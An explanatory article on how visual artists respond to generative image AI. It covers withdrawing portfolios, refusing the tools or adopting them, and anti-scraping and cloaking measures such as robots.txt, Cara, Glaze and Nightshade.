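# How artists respond to generative AI: withdrawing work from public view, refusing the tools, or adopting them

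## Image generators and the choices they set before artists

An image generator is a generative AI system that makes or edits pictures from a written prompt or an example image. These systems came into wide public use in 2022, and they affect visual artists (illustrators, painters, concept artists, photographers, designers) in two ways. Developers trained them on enormous numbers of pictures copied from the web, including work by artists who had not been asked for permission, and anyone can use them to make, within a minute or so, the kind of pictures that artists sell.

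Some artists have closed their accounts or now post less, some still post but refuse to use image generators, and some use them in their own work. The drawbacks of each response depend on how posted pictures come to be used to train a generator and on how posting helps an artist.

### The releases of 2022

Three image generators opened to the public within three months. Midjourney, a small San Francisco company, opened its generator of the same name on July 12. On July 20, OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list to try DALL-E 2, and on August 22, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024), an economic study of artists' posting habits, gives these three dates. OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list on September 28.

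Unlike the makers of the other two, the company behind Stable Diffusion released the whole model. People with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out a week later in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), and the licence allowed commercial use. This mattered a great deal to artists because, once the file was on thousands of private computers, no company could recall it or police what people typed into it.

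NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-assisted storytelling, added an anime-style image generator on October 3, 2022 (Dataconomy, 2022). DeviantArt, one of the largest sites where artists show their work, released its own generator in November.

The tools of late 2026 are faster and far more widely used. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The company's newest model can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, animate it, and keep a character consistent through several rounds of editing.

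### How posted pictures become training data

An image generator learns from training data, a very large collection of captioned images. Most companies keep theirs private. The best-documented public one is LAION-5B, and Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described in *LAION-5B* how they assembled it. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008. From the code of each page, they took the address of every image that had alt-text, a short description supplied for screen readers and search engines. They downloaded the images, discarding very small files and those with fewer than five characters of text. They then used a separate AI model, CLIP, to score how well each text matched its image, and removed the poor matches. This eliminated about 90 per cent of some 50 billion pairs, leaving 5.85 billion.

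These steps filter pictures by size, safety and how well they match their captions. None checks who made a picture or whether that person agreed to the copying. Pictures from portfolio pages are likely to pass, since artists tend to post large, clean images labeled with a title, a subject and their own name.

LAION-5B is a list of image addresses and captions. Whoever trains a model on it has to download the pictures, so deleting one has some effect. When Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to download images from LAION's lists for *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, they could retrieve only 74 per cent on average, because many links had died. But deleting a picture does not remove copies that other people have reposted, and LAION-5B holds an estimated 700 million duplicate images, a figure repeated in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models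 (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Deletion also does not change a model that has already learned from the picture.

Stable Diffusion and similar systems, called diffusion models, learn to remove random speckle, or noise, from pictures. During training, software adds noise to an image, and the model tries to predict that noise, using the caption as a guide. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After a vast number of rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. NovelAI's *Image Generation* gives its users the same explanation. OpenAI's current image models build pictures by a different method, but they also learn from images and text together.

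A trained image generator is much smaller than the data it was trained on. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described compressing "the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes", and a common estimate at the time was that a model of about 4 gigabytes had been trained on more than 100 terabytes of images. At that ratio, the model cannot hold copies of most of its training images, but it can hold some. Researchers have got these models to reproduce individual training images, which is more likely when the data contains duplicates.

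### How a generator imitates a named artist

If the captions on enough training pictures include one artist's name, training links that name to what the pictures have in common, such as palette, brushwork and favourite subjects. A user who types the name then gets an image closer to those features. The best-known case is Greg Rutkowski, who paints fantasy landscapes for games including Dungeons & Dragons. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reported that users had put Rutkowski's name into about 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts, roughly ten times the figure for Picasso or van Gogh.

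In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 10,000 prompts from a collection written by Midjourney users. About 15 per cent named one artist and another 11 per cent named several. The team also found that an artist's name has less effect on the image when the prompt is longer and contains more instructions.

Verma and colleagues studied how many pictures by an artist a model needs in its training data before it can imitate that artist. Testing this directly would mean training many models, each with a different number of pictures by the same artist, which they estimated would cost around $10 million for a single heavily pictured subject. Instead, they took two sets of 400 art styles, mostly identified by artists' names, that appear in the training data with very different frequencies. They had Stable Diffusion generate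 1,000 images in each style, scored how closely the results resembled the originals, and looked for the frequency at which resemblance jumps. Across three versions of Stable Diffusion, the jump came at between 112 and 241 images. An art expert who rated 20 of the styles by eye agreed with the computed threshold 95 per cent of the time.

The estimate covers only the models tested, and it assumes that every picture contributes equally to what the model learns and that all styles are about equally easy to learn. Even so, the number is low enough to worry a professional, since an illustrator who posts one finished piece every two weeks passes 200 in eight years.

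Imitators can also work from far fewer pictures by fine-tuning a finished model, which means giving it some extra training on a small, chosen set of images. In August 2022 Google researchers announced DreamBooth, a technique that could do this with three to five images, and within two weeks an outside engineer had published a free version for Stable Diffusion. *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022) describes how Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian engineering student in Canada, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, a Los Angeles illustrator and character designer. It took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Kalu put the result online for anyone to use, with Mengert's name as the word that triggers the style.

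Mengert told Baio that she would have refused permission if asked, and that she couldn't have granted it for many of the pictures anyway because clients such as Disney owned them. She also thought the 2022 model's imitation was shallow, because it reproduced her textures and colours but missed the expressions and characters that get her hired. Kalu later removed her name from the model.

Artists who keep most of their pictures off the web might leave too few for a general model to learn to imitate them. This does little against a determined imitator, who can work from the thirty or so pictures that any usable portfolio has to show.

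Some newer models respond less to artists' names. Su and colleagues found that in two of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, including an artist's name in the prompt often changed the image little or not at all, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training data. They added that a user might still get the artist's style by describing it.

### What a public portfolio is for

A portfolio platform is a website where artists show work to viewers, clients and employers. ArtStation, DeviantArt and Pixiv are among the largest. Lin describes several ways to earn money on DeviantArt, which had over 75 million members by June 2023. Artists can charge for high-resolution downloads, take commissions, sell monthly subscriptions, or sell "adoptables", character designs that the buyer takes over and develops. A few well-known members at the top of the market can make tens of thousands of dollars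 a month.

For many artists, the indirect returns probably matter more. Game and animation companies look through the site for people to hire, and students assemble portfolios there to apply to art schools. Viewers comment, mark favourites and write to the artist, which over years builds a reputation that newcomers can see at a glance. An artist who closes the account loses those followers and the place where the next client would have found the work. The loss is likely to be hardest on artists at the start of their careers, who have no regular clients to fall back on.

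Artists also learn from one another's posted work, which economists call a knowledge spillover. When an illustrator takes down ten years of paintings, the decision also hurts students who would have studied them, and the illustrator has no particular reason to take that into account.

Few artists can show their work to clients online without leaving it largely open to scraping, the automated copying of images from websites. UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?* summarises a review of more than 1,100 professional artists' websites. Over three quarters were on third-party hosting services, most of which do not let the artist edit robots.txt, the file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. Those visitors can also ignore the file.

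### Two separate decisions

Artists must decide how much work to show and whether to use generative AI. Withdrawal means showing less, for example by closing accounts, deleting images, posting less often or moving to closed channels. Refusal means not using generative AI in one's own work, whether or not that work stays online. Adoption means using it at any stage, from a reference image to the finished picture.

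Artists must decide whether to withdraw their work from public view, which concerns what strangers may do with their pictures, and whether to use image generators in making their own. They can choose either way on one regardless of what they choose on the other, though people often treat both decisions as a single attitude for or against AI.

An illustrator may paint without AI, post every finished piece, and run each file through Glaze, a cloaking tool that slightly alters pixels to mislead any model trained on the image. In a survey of 203 visual artists reported by UC San Diego, two thirds said they had used Glaze. Other artists refuse the tools and also withdraw their work, like the DeviantArt members who deactivated their accounts in November 2022 after learning that the site had included their pictures in training data by default. A game artist may paint the characters by hand, use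 a generator for the background, and post the result under their own name.

The fourth combination is to use AI while hiding work from scrapers, and the two choices are compatible. Baio fine-tuned a model on 30 photographs of himself in about twenty minutes, for about 40 cents. An illustrator could do the same with 30 of their own drawings, use the private model to rough out commissions, and keep the drawings off the open web so that nobody else can train a model on them.

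Both decisions come in degrees. In the same survey, 60 per cent of the artists had cut back on what they share online, and 51 per cent shared only low-resolution images, which still let a client judge the work but give a scraper less. For *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, though some dropped out. Many of the painters resisted AI at first and later used it for limited tasks, such as references, backgrounds, rough sketches and drafts for clients, while some went on refusing it. The same person could keep AI out of one stage of the work and use it for another in the same year. A hobbyist who keeps AI out of finished pictures but tries it for references counts as an adopter on the definition above, but might well deny being one. Surveys that ask only whether an artist "uses AI" group that hobbyist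 with someone who sells a generator's output unaltered. It helps to distinguish AI-assisted work, where a person makes much of the image, from AI-generated work, where the image comes mainly from the generator.

### Measuring a change in posting

Suppose a portfolio platform adds an image generator and its artists post less over the following months. The generator may be the reason, but the site may already have been in decline, or people may have gone back to the office. To separate these explanations, economists compare two groups on the same site, one more exposed to the generator than the other. Lin, for instance, compares digital artists with people who make jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand. The method is called difference-in-differences, and a small invented example shows the arithmetic.

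| Average posts per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed artists | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Less exposed artists | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The less exposed artists' output fell by one post a month, which is assumed to be the decline all artists would have had without the generator. The exposed artists' output fell by three. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −3 − (−1) = −2 posts a month. Exposed artists made 7 posts instead of the expected 9, a fall of about 22 per cent.

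The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the event. Researchers usually check whether the two moved together in the months before it. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though no check can prove what would have happened afterwards. A wave of layoffs at game studios in the same month would violate the assumption, since digital painters looking for work might post more while woodworkers carried on as before, and the estimate would then understate the real fall. The comparison group can also react to the event itself. If the woodworkers dropped from 10 posts a month to 9 only because some of them left in sympathy with the painters, then the generator reduced the painters' posting by three posts a month, but the method gives an estimate of two.

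## The case for withdrawing work from public view

The simplest argument for withdrawal is that developers trained image generators on artists' pictures without permission and may train the next model on any picture that stays online. Any artist can stop supplying pictures, even though few can make a company honour a refusal.

### What withdrawing artists object to

Bakuhatsu, a 19-year-old character designer, told the Romanian site start-up.ro in late 2024 that X "has stolen millions of works without our consent". She expected X to keep doing this even to people who opted out. Iris Compiet, the creator of *Faeries of the Faultlines*, was concerned about her personal photos as well as her art. In Creative Bloq's *Artists stand up for their rights against AI threats*, she said the idea of Meta scraping her Facebook pictures of her late father "just sickens me".

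Artists also object that they aren't paid for the use of their work. In a June 2024 Washington Post report, *Artists flee Instagram for new app Cara*, freelance illustrator Allie Sullberg complained that Meta was presenting AI as a tool for creators, although they gain nothing when it trains on their work.

Some artists fear that posting their work helps to build AI systems that will compete with them. *Artists are terrified Instagram is stealing their work* (Business Insider, 2024) describes three artists who worried that Meta's image generator, Emu, would imitate their styles and that posting therefore put their jobs at risk. Kelly McKernan, an illustrator in Nashville, told the Post that their income fell 30 per cent from 2022 to 2023, as AI images spread. The drop may have had other causes, but McKernan had also searched for their own name on Google and found that the first result was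 an AI image in their style.

Other artists mainly want to control who, if anyone, may work in their style. Hollie Mengert, an illustrator whose pictures a stranger used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, said in *Invasive Diffusion* that it "felt invasive that my name was on this tool". She would have refused permission, so a licence fee would not have settled the matter.

The last argument is that withdrawing work gives artists bargaining power. Meta needs artists' pictures to train on and their posts to keep other people on its sites, so it would be worse off if enough of them left. McKernan, who is suing Midjourney and Stability AI with two other artists, hoped that creators' actions would add to the pressure from the lawsuits and push AI companies to change their policies.

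### From posting less to closing the account

The mildest form of withdrawal is to post less often. Some artists leave their old posts up and add nothing new. KSL's *'I feel violated'* reports that Brian Kershisnik, an established Utah artist, planned to do this on Instagram. In 2023, LMU Magazine reported that Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago computer scientist who co-created Glaze, thought some artists might go further and stop promoting work even on their own websites.

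A second approach is to post only fragments. Compiet planned to take down many of her Instagram posts and use the account "just to give teasers" that would direct people to her website, newsletter and subscription-based Patreon page. A cropped detail lets followers know about a new piece but gives scrapers only a small part of the image.

Artists can limit finished pictures to paying subscribers or a closed group. Scientific American noted that a paywall or log-in page prevents scraping but reduces the audience. It may also strengthen the artist's legal position in some countries. In July 2026, Singapore's data protection regulator issued guidelines that let AI developers scrape publicly available data without consent, as Nanda (2026) reported in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*. If personal data is behind a paywall or registration page, however, developers must carefully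 assess whether it still counts as public. Any subscriber can still save a picture and repost it.

Deleting images is a bigger step than posting less, because it also deletes the comments on them. When an artist called Yawei removed their work from X in November 2024, they left one picture up because they didn't have "the heart to delete all those lovely comments". Some members of DeviantArt and of LOFTER, a Chinese platform, went furthest and closed their accounts after those sites introduced image generators. Closing an account is harder to reverse than posting less, since an artist who returns may have to rebuild an audience from nothing.

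### EyeEm's terms and X's terms

EyeEm, a Berlin photo-sharing company, filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and Freepik, a Spanish stock-image company, took it over. In 2024 EyeEm introduced terms and conditions that let it make members' photographs available for AI training. The terms provided no opt-out, as Ernst explained in *EyeEm*, so a photographer who objected had to delete the pictures. If EyeEm had already featured a photo in its magazine or on social media, removal could take up to 180 days, and the company guaranteed removal within that time only to people who asked by email.

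EyeEm also sold licences for its members' photos, so anyone who deleted their photos to avoid AI training gave up those sales. The site held more than 32 million images from 8 million users, an average of about four each, so a typical member's departure would have made no difference to the company.

X published new terms on October 16, 2024, that took effect on November 15, according to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*. Under these terms, anyone who posted gave the company a licence that covered "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models", as Maruf quoted in *X changed its terms of service to let its AI train*. X had earlier promised not to train Grok, its AI model, on posts from private accounts. The new terms did not exempt those posts, and BusinessDay found it unclear whether users could still opt out through their settings.

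Many artists responded to X's new terms by deleting their posts and moving to Bluesky or Tumblr. X was already using posts for Grok before the change, as Social Media Today pointed out. The new terms gave that practice a clearer legal basis.

A second wave of departures followed about a year later. In December 2025 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a button that let any user have Grok alter any picture on the site. X did not notify the person who posted the picture, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). Some users found settings that seemed to switch the feature off, but Niche Gamer's *X adds Grok-powered AI image editor* reported that these did not stop other people from editing their images. Creative Bloq's *Controversial new AI image editor has artists deserting X again* reported that many artists announced they would no longer post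 pictures on X. One planned to use the account only for announcements and to upload finished drawings to Bluesky.

On January 9, 2026, Musk's company xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) attributed the decision to condemnation of a different use of the tool, undressing women and children in pictures. The artists' departures seem to have played little part, and anyone who paid could still edit images.

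### From Instagram to Cara

Cara, a portfolio site and social network for artists, grew out of a dispute at ArtStation. In late 2022, many artists wanted ArtStation to ban the AI-generated images that were filling the site. ArtStation refused, saying it did not want to stifle AI research. According to Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*, Jingna Zhang, a Singaporean photographer based in the United States, had hoped for a ban and decided to build an alternative. She paid for it herself, worked with volunteers, and launched it in January 2023.

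Cara does not train AI on its members' work or let them post AI-generated art. It checks uploads with detection software from a company called Hive, and it has Glaze built in. It also attaches a "NoAI" tag to every image to tell AI companies that the owner does not consent to scraping, though scrapers can ignore the tag.

The site had about 40,000 users when Meta angered artists on Instagram. In May 2024 Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, said the company trained Emu on public photos and text from Instagram and Facebook. Meta then notified European users that it would train AI on their posts from June 26. Meta told the Post that it had no opt-out, although people in some places could object under local privacy law.

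Artists in Europe had a low opinion of that right. Eva Toorenent, an artist who campaigns against the misuse of AI, said Meta had rejected her attempt to opt out a few months earlier. Compiet was able to file an objection but called it an "empty gesture", because Meta warned it might still use her pictures if someone else posted them.

Cara reached 650,000 users within about a week and more than a million within a few more weeks. On June 6 Zhang learned that the surge had added $96,280 to her server bill. Storing images accounted for only about 15 per cent of Cara's costs, because likes, comments and notifications put far more load on the database. The app crashed repeatedly. Christina Kent, a San Francisco painter, found that Cara had labelled one of her paintings as AI-generated, and she had not been able to get the label removed.

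Artists who joined Cara did not always leave Instagram. Kent opened a Cara account but kept her Instagram page, which had nearly 75,000 followers. Noah Smith, an animation student in Singapore, was also on both. Cara's registration figures are therefore a better measure of how many people wanted an alternative than of how many withdrew.

By August 2026 Cara had 1.5 million registered users, so it had added at most half a million in the two years after the rush. Volunteers still ran it, Zhang still funded it, and it was still in beta testing. That month scrapers copied its images three times.

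The first scraper, nicknamed Heft, took over 12 million pictures, about 12 terabytes. He wrote on Reddit that it had been a "fun project" and had cost him less than $10, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026). The scrape cost Zhang a few thousand dollars in server fees. When he saw how upset people were, Heft apologised, deleted the data and began working with Zhang on a tool to help artists check whether someone had scraped their work. A second person, who had never scraped a site before and relied on AI tools to do it, put Cara images on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The images were still there in late August despite many requests to take them down. By then, Zhang had raised $70,000 for legal action.

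Some people who defended the scraping told artists not to post anything they did not want others to use. Zhang rejected this in AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026): "A door not being bank vault-strong isn't an invitation to violate." This is a good answer about blame, but the critics were right that people can copy whatever they can see. Artists who moved from Instagram to Cara escaped a company that trained AI on their posts, but their pictures stayed public. Only the closed channels, or not posting at all, deal with outside scrapers.

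### Old copies and datasets of billions

Even a complete withdrawal comes too late for work that developers have already copied. David Revoy, a comic artist with more than 20 years of art online, wrote in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (2026) that image generators had been trained on it without his consent. Artists also cannot withdraw pictures that belong to someone else. Mengert's corporate clients can keep publishing the illustrations they own, whatever she does with her site.

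Artists who withdraw their work from public view say they are protecting their future work. A model trained in 2024 has learned nothing from a picture painted in 2026, so if the painter has changed style since, the model can imitate only the earlier style. According to the Post, many artists felt that protecting future work was the only real power they had.

Critics can also argue that withdrawing work barely shrinks the supply of training images. Developers need billions of captioned images to train a general image generator, as PetaPixel noted about the Cara scrape. All 12 million pictures on Cara would amount to about 0.2 per cent of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion. An illustrator who removed 500 pictures from a collection that size would reduce it by less than one part in ten million.

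The objection that one artist's withdrawal makes no difference is decisive against some reasons for withdrawing but weak against others. It will not stop clients from buying cheap generated pictures, because a generator can produce dragons just as well without that artist's dragons. But an artist who keeps most pictures offline may leave a general model too few to imitate their style, although fine-tuning can do it with fewer. Artists who object on grounds of consent can also reasonably refuse to contribute to something that will go ahead without them.

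### Withdrawal as protest

An artist who leaves without others bears all the losses, while any concession the company makes benefits everyone, including those who stayed. Bakuhatsu described this dilemma for artists who had spent years building a following: protecting themselves and the wider community might mean losing their "financial comfort and years of marketing work". Most people will therefore wait for others to leave first.

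Protest has worked at least once. In March 2023, LOFTER took its image generator offline two days after opening it to the public, when artists objected. But LOFTER depends on the people who post there, while artists are a small part of Instagram. The argument with Meta continued after artists rushed to Cara. In July 2026, the company's new Muse Image tool caused another dispute over consent, and SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged all Instagram users to opt out of it (Axios, 2026, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*). ArtStation responded slowly, but by September 2026 it was acting against AI art (Foley, 2026, *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*). After nearly four years, it is hard to tell how much the artists who left influenced that decision.

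Zhang also values the move to Cara as evidence of support for artists' rights. She said people used to dismiss the campaign as "a few loud activists", and that a million sign-ups had proved them wrong. That number can help the campaign with lawmakers and journalists even if Meta ignores it.

Other artists think protest is a reason to stay. Meridian Culpepper, an animation artist in Los Angeles, kept an Instagram account because companies like Meta set an example for the rest of the industry. "I'm not going to delete my account and run away," Culpepper told Business Insider.

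### The cost in commissions

The most practical objection to withdrawal is that artists need clients to find them. Toorenent has campaigned against the misuse of AI and was the first to publish a painting treated with Nightshade, a tool that alters an image so that it damages models trained on it. But she stayed on Instagram, telling Creative Bloq that she doubted she could make a full-time living from art without it, because almost all her clients found her there. Ana Bidault, an illustrator who had spent almost ten years building her following, called the site "my window to the world". Kent stayed because her collectors were there.

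A new platform rarely replaces the audience an artist loses by leaving an old one. Peppers, who draws fan art, had 9,000 followers on X and just over 300 on Bluesky when she spoke to start-up.ro, and she had not decided what to do. She had watched friends leave X, get little response on the sites they moved to, and lose the motivation to draw. During the Instagram protest, many artists said they did not have the energy for yet another platform, according to Creative Bloq's *Artists threaten to leave Instagram in droves over AI art training*.

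Partial withdrawal is an attempt to keep clients while giving scrapers less. Compiet does this with teasers. Kent does it, in a way, by opening accounts on Cara and YouTube, which would make it easier to leave Instagram later. Followers may also be worth less than they seem. Kershisnik, who sells mostly through galleries, said his Instagram followers seldom became customers, and he did not expect to lose much business by stopping.

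Kershisnik built his career before artists needed Instagram, and he thought Meta's plans were a serious threat to people just starting theirs. They have the most to gain from withdrawing their work, since most of it is still ahead of them and no model has learned their style yet, but they also have the greatest need for strangers to see their pictures.

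## The case for staying visible while refusing the tools

An illustrator who lives on commissions can keep a portfolio online, refuse to use image generators, and try to change what websites and AI companies do with posted pictures. Clients can still find the artist, which avoids the main drawback of withdrawal, and students can still study the paintings, but scrapers can still copy them. Whether this approach works therefore depends on how well artists can protect pictures in public view, and on whether art sites give in to members who stay and complain.

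### Fifteen artists on why they refuse

Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024 for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. They recruited through a web form on Reddit and Twitter that invited both positive and negative views of generative AI, but most who replied were critical. Nine of the 15 artists disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight never used it, and only one used it more than rarely.

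The 15 artists interviewed included illustrators, fan artists, fiction writers, musicians and people who worked in musical theatre. Only one lived mainly from art, so few would have lost much income by refusing the tools. Interviews with this group are better evidence of why people refuse than of how many do.

Many of them objected that developers had trained models on art without asking. One fan artist compared this to tracing. Fan artists condemn copying another person's drawing without permission, but they accept drawing over a "base", a template its creator has shared for that purpose. An illustrator said she had made a "deliberate" decision not to use the tools because artists had not consented. Another participant, who embroiders and writes fan fiction, felt guilty after asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values".

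Participants also worried about other people's jobs, though most of them sold little art themselves. One expected managers to cut a one-week deadline to two days because the artist now had a faster tool. Several were less concerned about private use than about use for profit.

Other objections were about the process of making art. Five of the 15 made art as gifts, and one gave friends pottery to remind them that they were loved. Someone who values a gift for the hours a friend put into it gains little from a tool that makes the object faster.

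Artists who object to the lack of consent might use a generator trained only on licensed pictures. One participant said consent would make the technology "a lot more ethical", though she still feared that people would use it to make derogatory images. Artists who care about making the pictures themselves would have no more reason to use such a generator than before.

Refusing the tools has the same weakness as withdrawal when only a few people do it, since a developer will hardly notice a few missing subscriptions. Taylor and colleagues answer that refusal keeps AI use from becoming normal. That is plausible in a fan community, where members know one another and care what the others think, but less so in a studio where a manager chooses the software.

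The refusers did not all reject the same uses of AI. A science-fiction writer and illustrator would never use it to write her stories but used it to edit pitch letters. One participant refused the tools and had also stopped posting art online, sharing it only "person to person".

Some artists in these communities try to expose undisclosed AI images by looking for mistakes such as extra fingers, and they sometimes accuse people who drew the picture by hand. One participant's friends had begun to record time-lapse videos of themselves drawing, or to draw in a more distinctive style, so they could defend themselves. Artists who stay visible and refuse AI may therefore have to prove that they don't use it.

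### What robots.txt can and cannot stop

A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to make a separate request to each automated visitor, or crawler, by name. An illustrator could allow Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, and disallow GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. If both companies comply, clients can still find the portfolio through Google, and OpenAI's crawler does not copy it.

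Ignoring the file is bad etiquette but not illegal, as Columbia Journalism Review put it. The file also applies only to the site that hosts it, so it doesn't cover a fan's repost elsewhere.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested which AI crawlers comply with robots.txt by putting the files on websites they controlled and monitoring visits. Their list contained 24 names that AI companies use for crawlers or crawling preferences. Seven crawlers complied, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, but Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. Most of the others never visited, so the team could not test them.

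CCBot, the crawler of the public web archive Common Crawl, was among those that obeyed. This helps artists because the image addresses in the LAION-5B dataset came from that archive. An artist who blocks CCBot keeps their site's pages out of future versions of the archive and out of datasets built from those versions.

Crawlers that fetch pages to answer a chatbot user's question comply less often, and UC San Diego reported that most of them ignore robots.txt. Companies say they don't train directly on pages fetched this way, but Liu and colleagues point out that the content could still reach a model if the company later trains on its users' conversations. A hobbyist with a scraping script, like the man who copied Cara, can also ignore robots.txt.

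Active blocking does not rely on the crawler's cooperation. A network company such as Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors and refuses to deliver pages to crawlers it recognises. In July 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission (Cloudflare, 2025). Liu and colleagues found this kind of blocking stronger than robots.txt, but it missed some crawlers and could not stop training by Google or Meta. Google has no separate crawler for AI training to block. Blocking Googlebot would also remove the artist from search results, so the artist has to use robots.txt to ask Google not to train on the pages.

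### NoAI tags and opt-out registries

Cara attaches a "NoAI" tag to its images, a line of web page code that DeviantArt devised in 2022. Few sites outside the art world adopted it. Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024 and found the tag on 17. Because the tag is so rare, a developer who ignores it is unlikely to be noticed.

Spawning, a start-up that builds consent tools for AI training data, introduced a file called ai.txt that applies later, when a developer downloads the pictures listed in a dataset such as LAION-5B. Software that supports ai.txt checks the artist's wishes at that point. An artist can therefore object to the use of a picture after it has been listed and still keep it out of the next model, provided the developer uses such software.

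Spawning also ran an opt-out registry, a central list of images whose owners did not want them in training data. Artists could search LAION-5B on Spawning's website, Have I Been Trained, and mark their own pictures. Stability AI agreed to leave marked images out of Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023, before training began, the list had reached 80 million images, equal to about 1.4 per cent of LAION-5B. Most came in bulk through platforms, including ArtStation and Shutterstock, rather than from artists searching for their own pictures.

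Unlike deleting a picture, the registry covered listed images on sites the artist did not control. But artists who had never agreed to the copying had to hear of the registry, find every duplicate, and hope that the next developer would honour the same list. Many of the artists who stay online want an opt-in rule, which would instead require developers to find them and ask permission.

### Glaze and Nightshade

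The cloaking tools Glaze and Nightshade are meant to work after someone has copied a picture. Ben Zhao, Shawn Shan and their colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in early 2024.

Glaze protects an artist's style. Suppose an illustrator paints in soft watercolour. The software first chooses a very different style, such as thick oil paint, and makes a temporary copy of the picture in that style. It then searches for small changes to the original that make a model's internal description of it resemble the description of the oil version. If x is the original picture, s is the oil version, and F is the function that turns a picture into the model's description, Glaze looks for a change d such that

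F(x + d) ≈ F(s), with d too small for most viewers to notice.

The artist posts x + d, the original picture plus a small change to its pixels, which still looks like a watercolour to a person. A stranger once fine-tuned a generator on Hollie Mengert's illustrations. If someone did the same with 30 of these altered pictures, the model should produce something closer to oil paint when prompted with the artist's name.

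Nightshade interferes with what a model learns about a subject. It might change a painting of a dog so that a model's description of it resembles that of a cat, while the caption still reads "dog". A model trained on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. This takes fewer pictures than the size of the datasets suggests, because only a small share of training images show any one subject. In the developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one subject in SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion.

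Artists who use Glaze hope to protect their own portfolios. Nightshade does little to protect an individual picture, but its developers want to make training on unlicensed images so risky and expensive that companies choose to pay for licences, which would benefit artists in general.

Security researchers have found serious limits to both tools. Since 2024, several teams have shown that people can weaken or remove the changes the tools make to pictures, and that software can learn to recognise treated pictures. The changes also work less well on models that describe images differently from those the tools were designed against. Stronger settings protect better but leave visible marks, especially on flat areas of colour.

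Timing makes these limits harder to overcome. An artist can use only the protection available when posting a picture, but an imitator can save the picture and wait for a better way to remove that protection. Updating Glaze later does not protect copies already downloaded.

The developers reply that they never offered Glaze as a permanent solution. They warn users that future methods may defeat it, and they have updated it in response to attacks. They consider it still useful if it makes imitation slower and less reliable, because many imitators will not make the extra effort.

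This is a good answer to casual imitators but a much weaker one to a company that can clean millions of pictures automatically. The extra trouble is also likely to shrink as AI tools take over the technical work, as they did for the beginner who scraped Cara in 2026. Artists who would have posted anyway lose little by using Glaze apart from time and some image quality, but those who post only because Glaze seems to make it safe are taking a larger risk.

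### The survey of 203 artists

Liu and colleagues, of UC San Diego and the University of Chicago, also ran the survey of 203 professional visual artists in which two thirds had used Glaze and 60 per cent had cut back on what they share online. They presented the study at the Internet Measurement Conference in October 2025, but a version of the paper was public in November 2024, so the answers date from 2024 or earlier.

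| What else the artists reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had tried to keep their work out of training data | close to 80% |
| Wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers | 96% |
| Had never heard of robots.txt | 59% |

Many artists who learned about robots.txt during the survey wanted to use it, though most did not trust AI companies to respect it.

Zhao and Shan, the co-authors from Chicago, helped create Glaze. A sample with so many Glaze users probably leans towards artists who were already worried about AI, so these shares may be too high for visual artists in general. The survey is better evidence of what worried artists do. A majority used Glaze and a majority posted less, so some must have combined protecting their pictures with partial withdrawal.

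Most of these artists could not have used robots.txt even if they had known about it, because their website hosts seldom let them edit the file. Squarespace was the only host in the study with a simple switch for blocking AI crawlers, and just 17 per cent of the artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. When so few people change a setting, the host's default applies to most of the pictures.

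### ArtStation's protest of December 2022

The longest dispute over such a default took place at ArtStation, where game and film studios look for artists. Luke Plunkett, who ran an art feature at the games site Kotaku for over a decade, estimates in *ArtStation Has New Owners* (2026) that 90 to 95 per cent of the portfolio links he published led to ArtStation. A concept artist who leaves the site therefore gives up a great deal.

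Many users of image generators added "Trending on Artstation" to their prompts to get polished digital art, according to The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022). The phrase probably worked because models had learned to connect Artstation's name with the kind of art its members made.

AI-generated images began to appear on ArtStation's home page in early December 2022. Members responded by uploading a picture of a stop sign with the words "No To AI Images". They posted it thousands of times within a week and filled the trending page, as Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reported.

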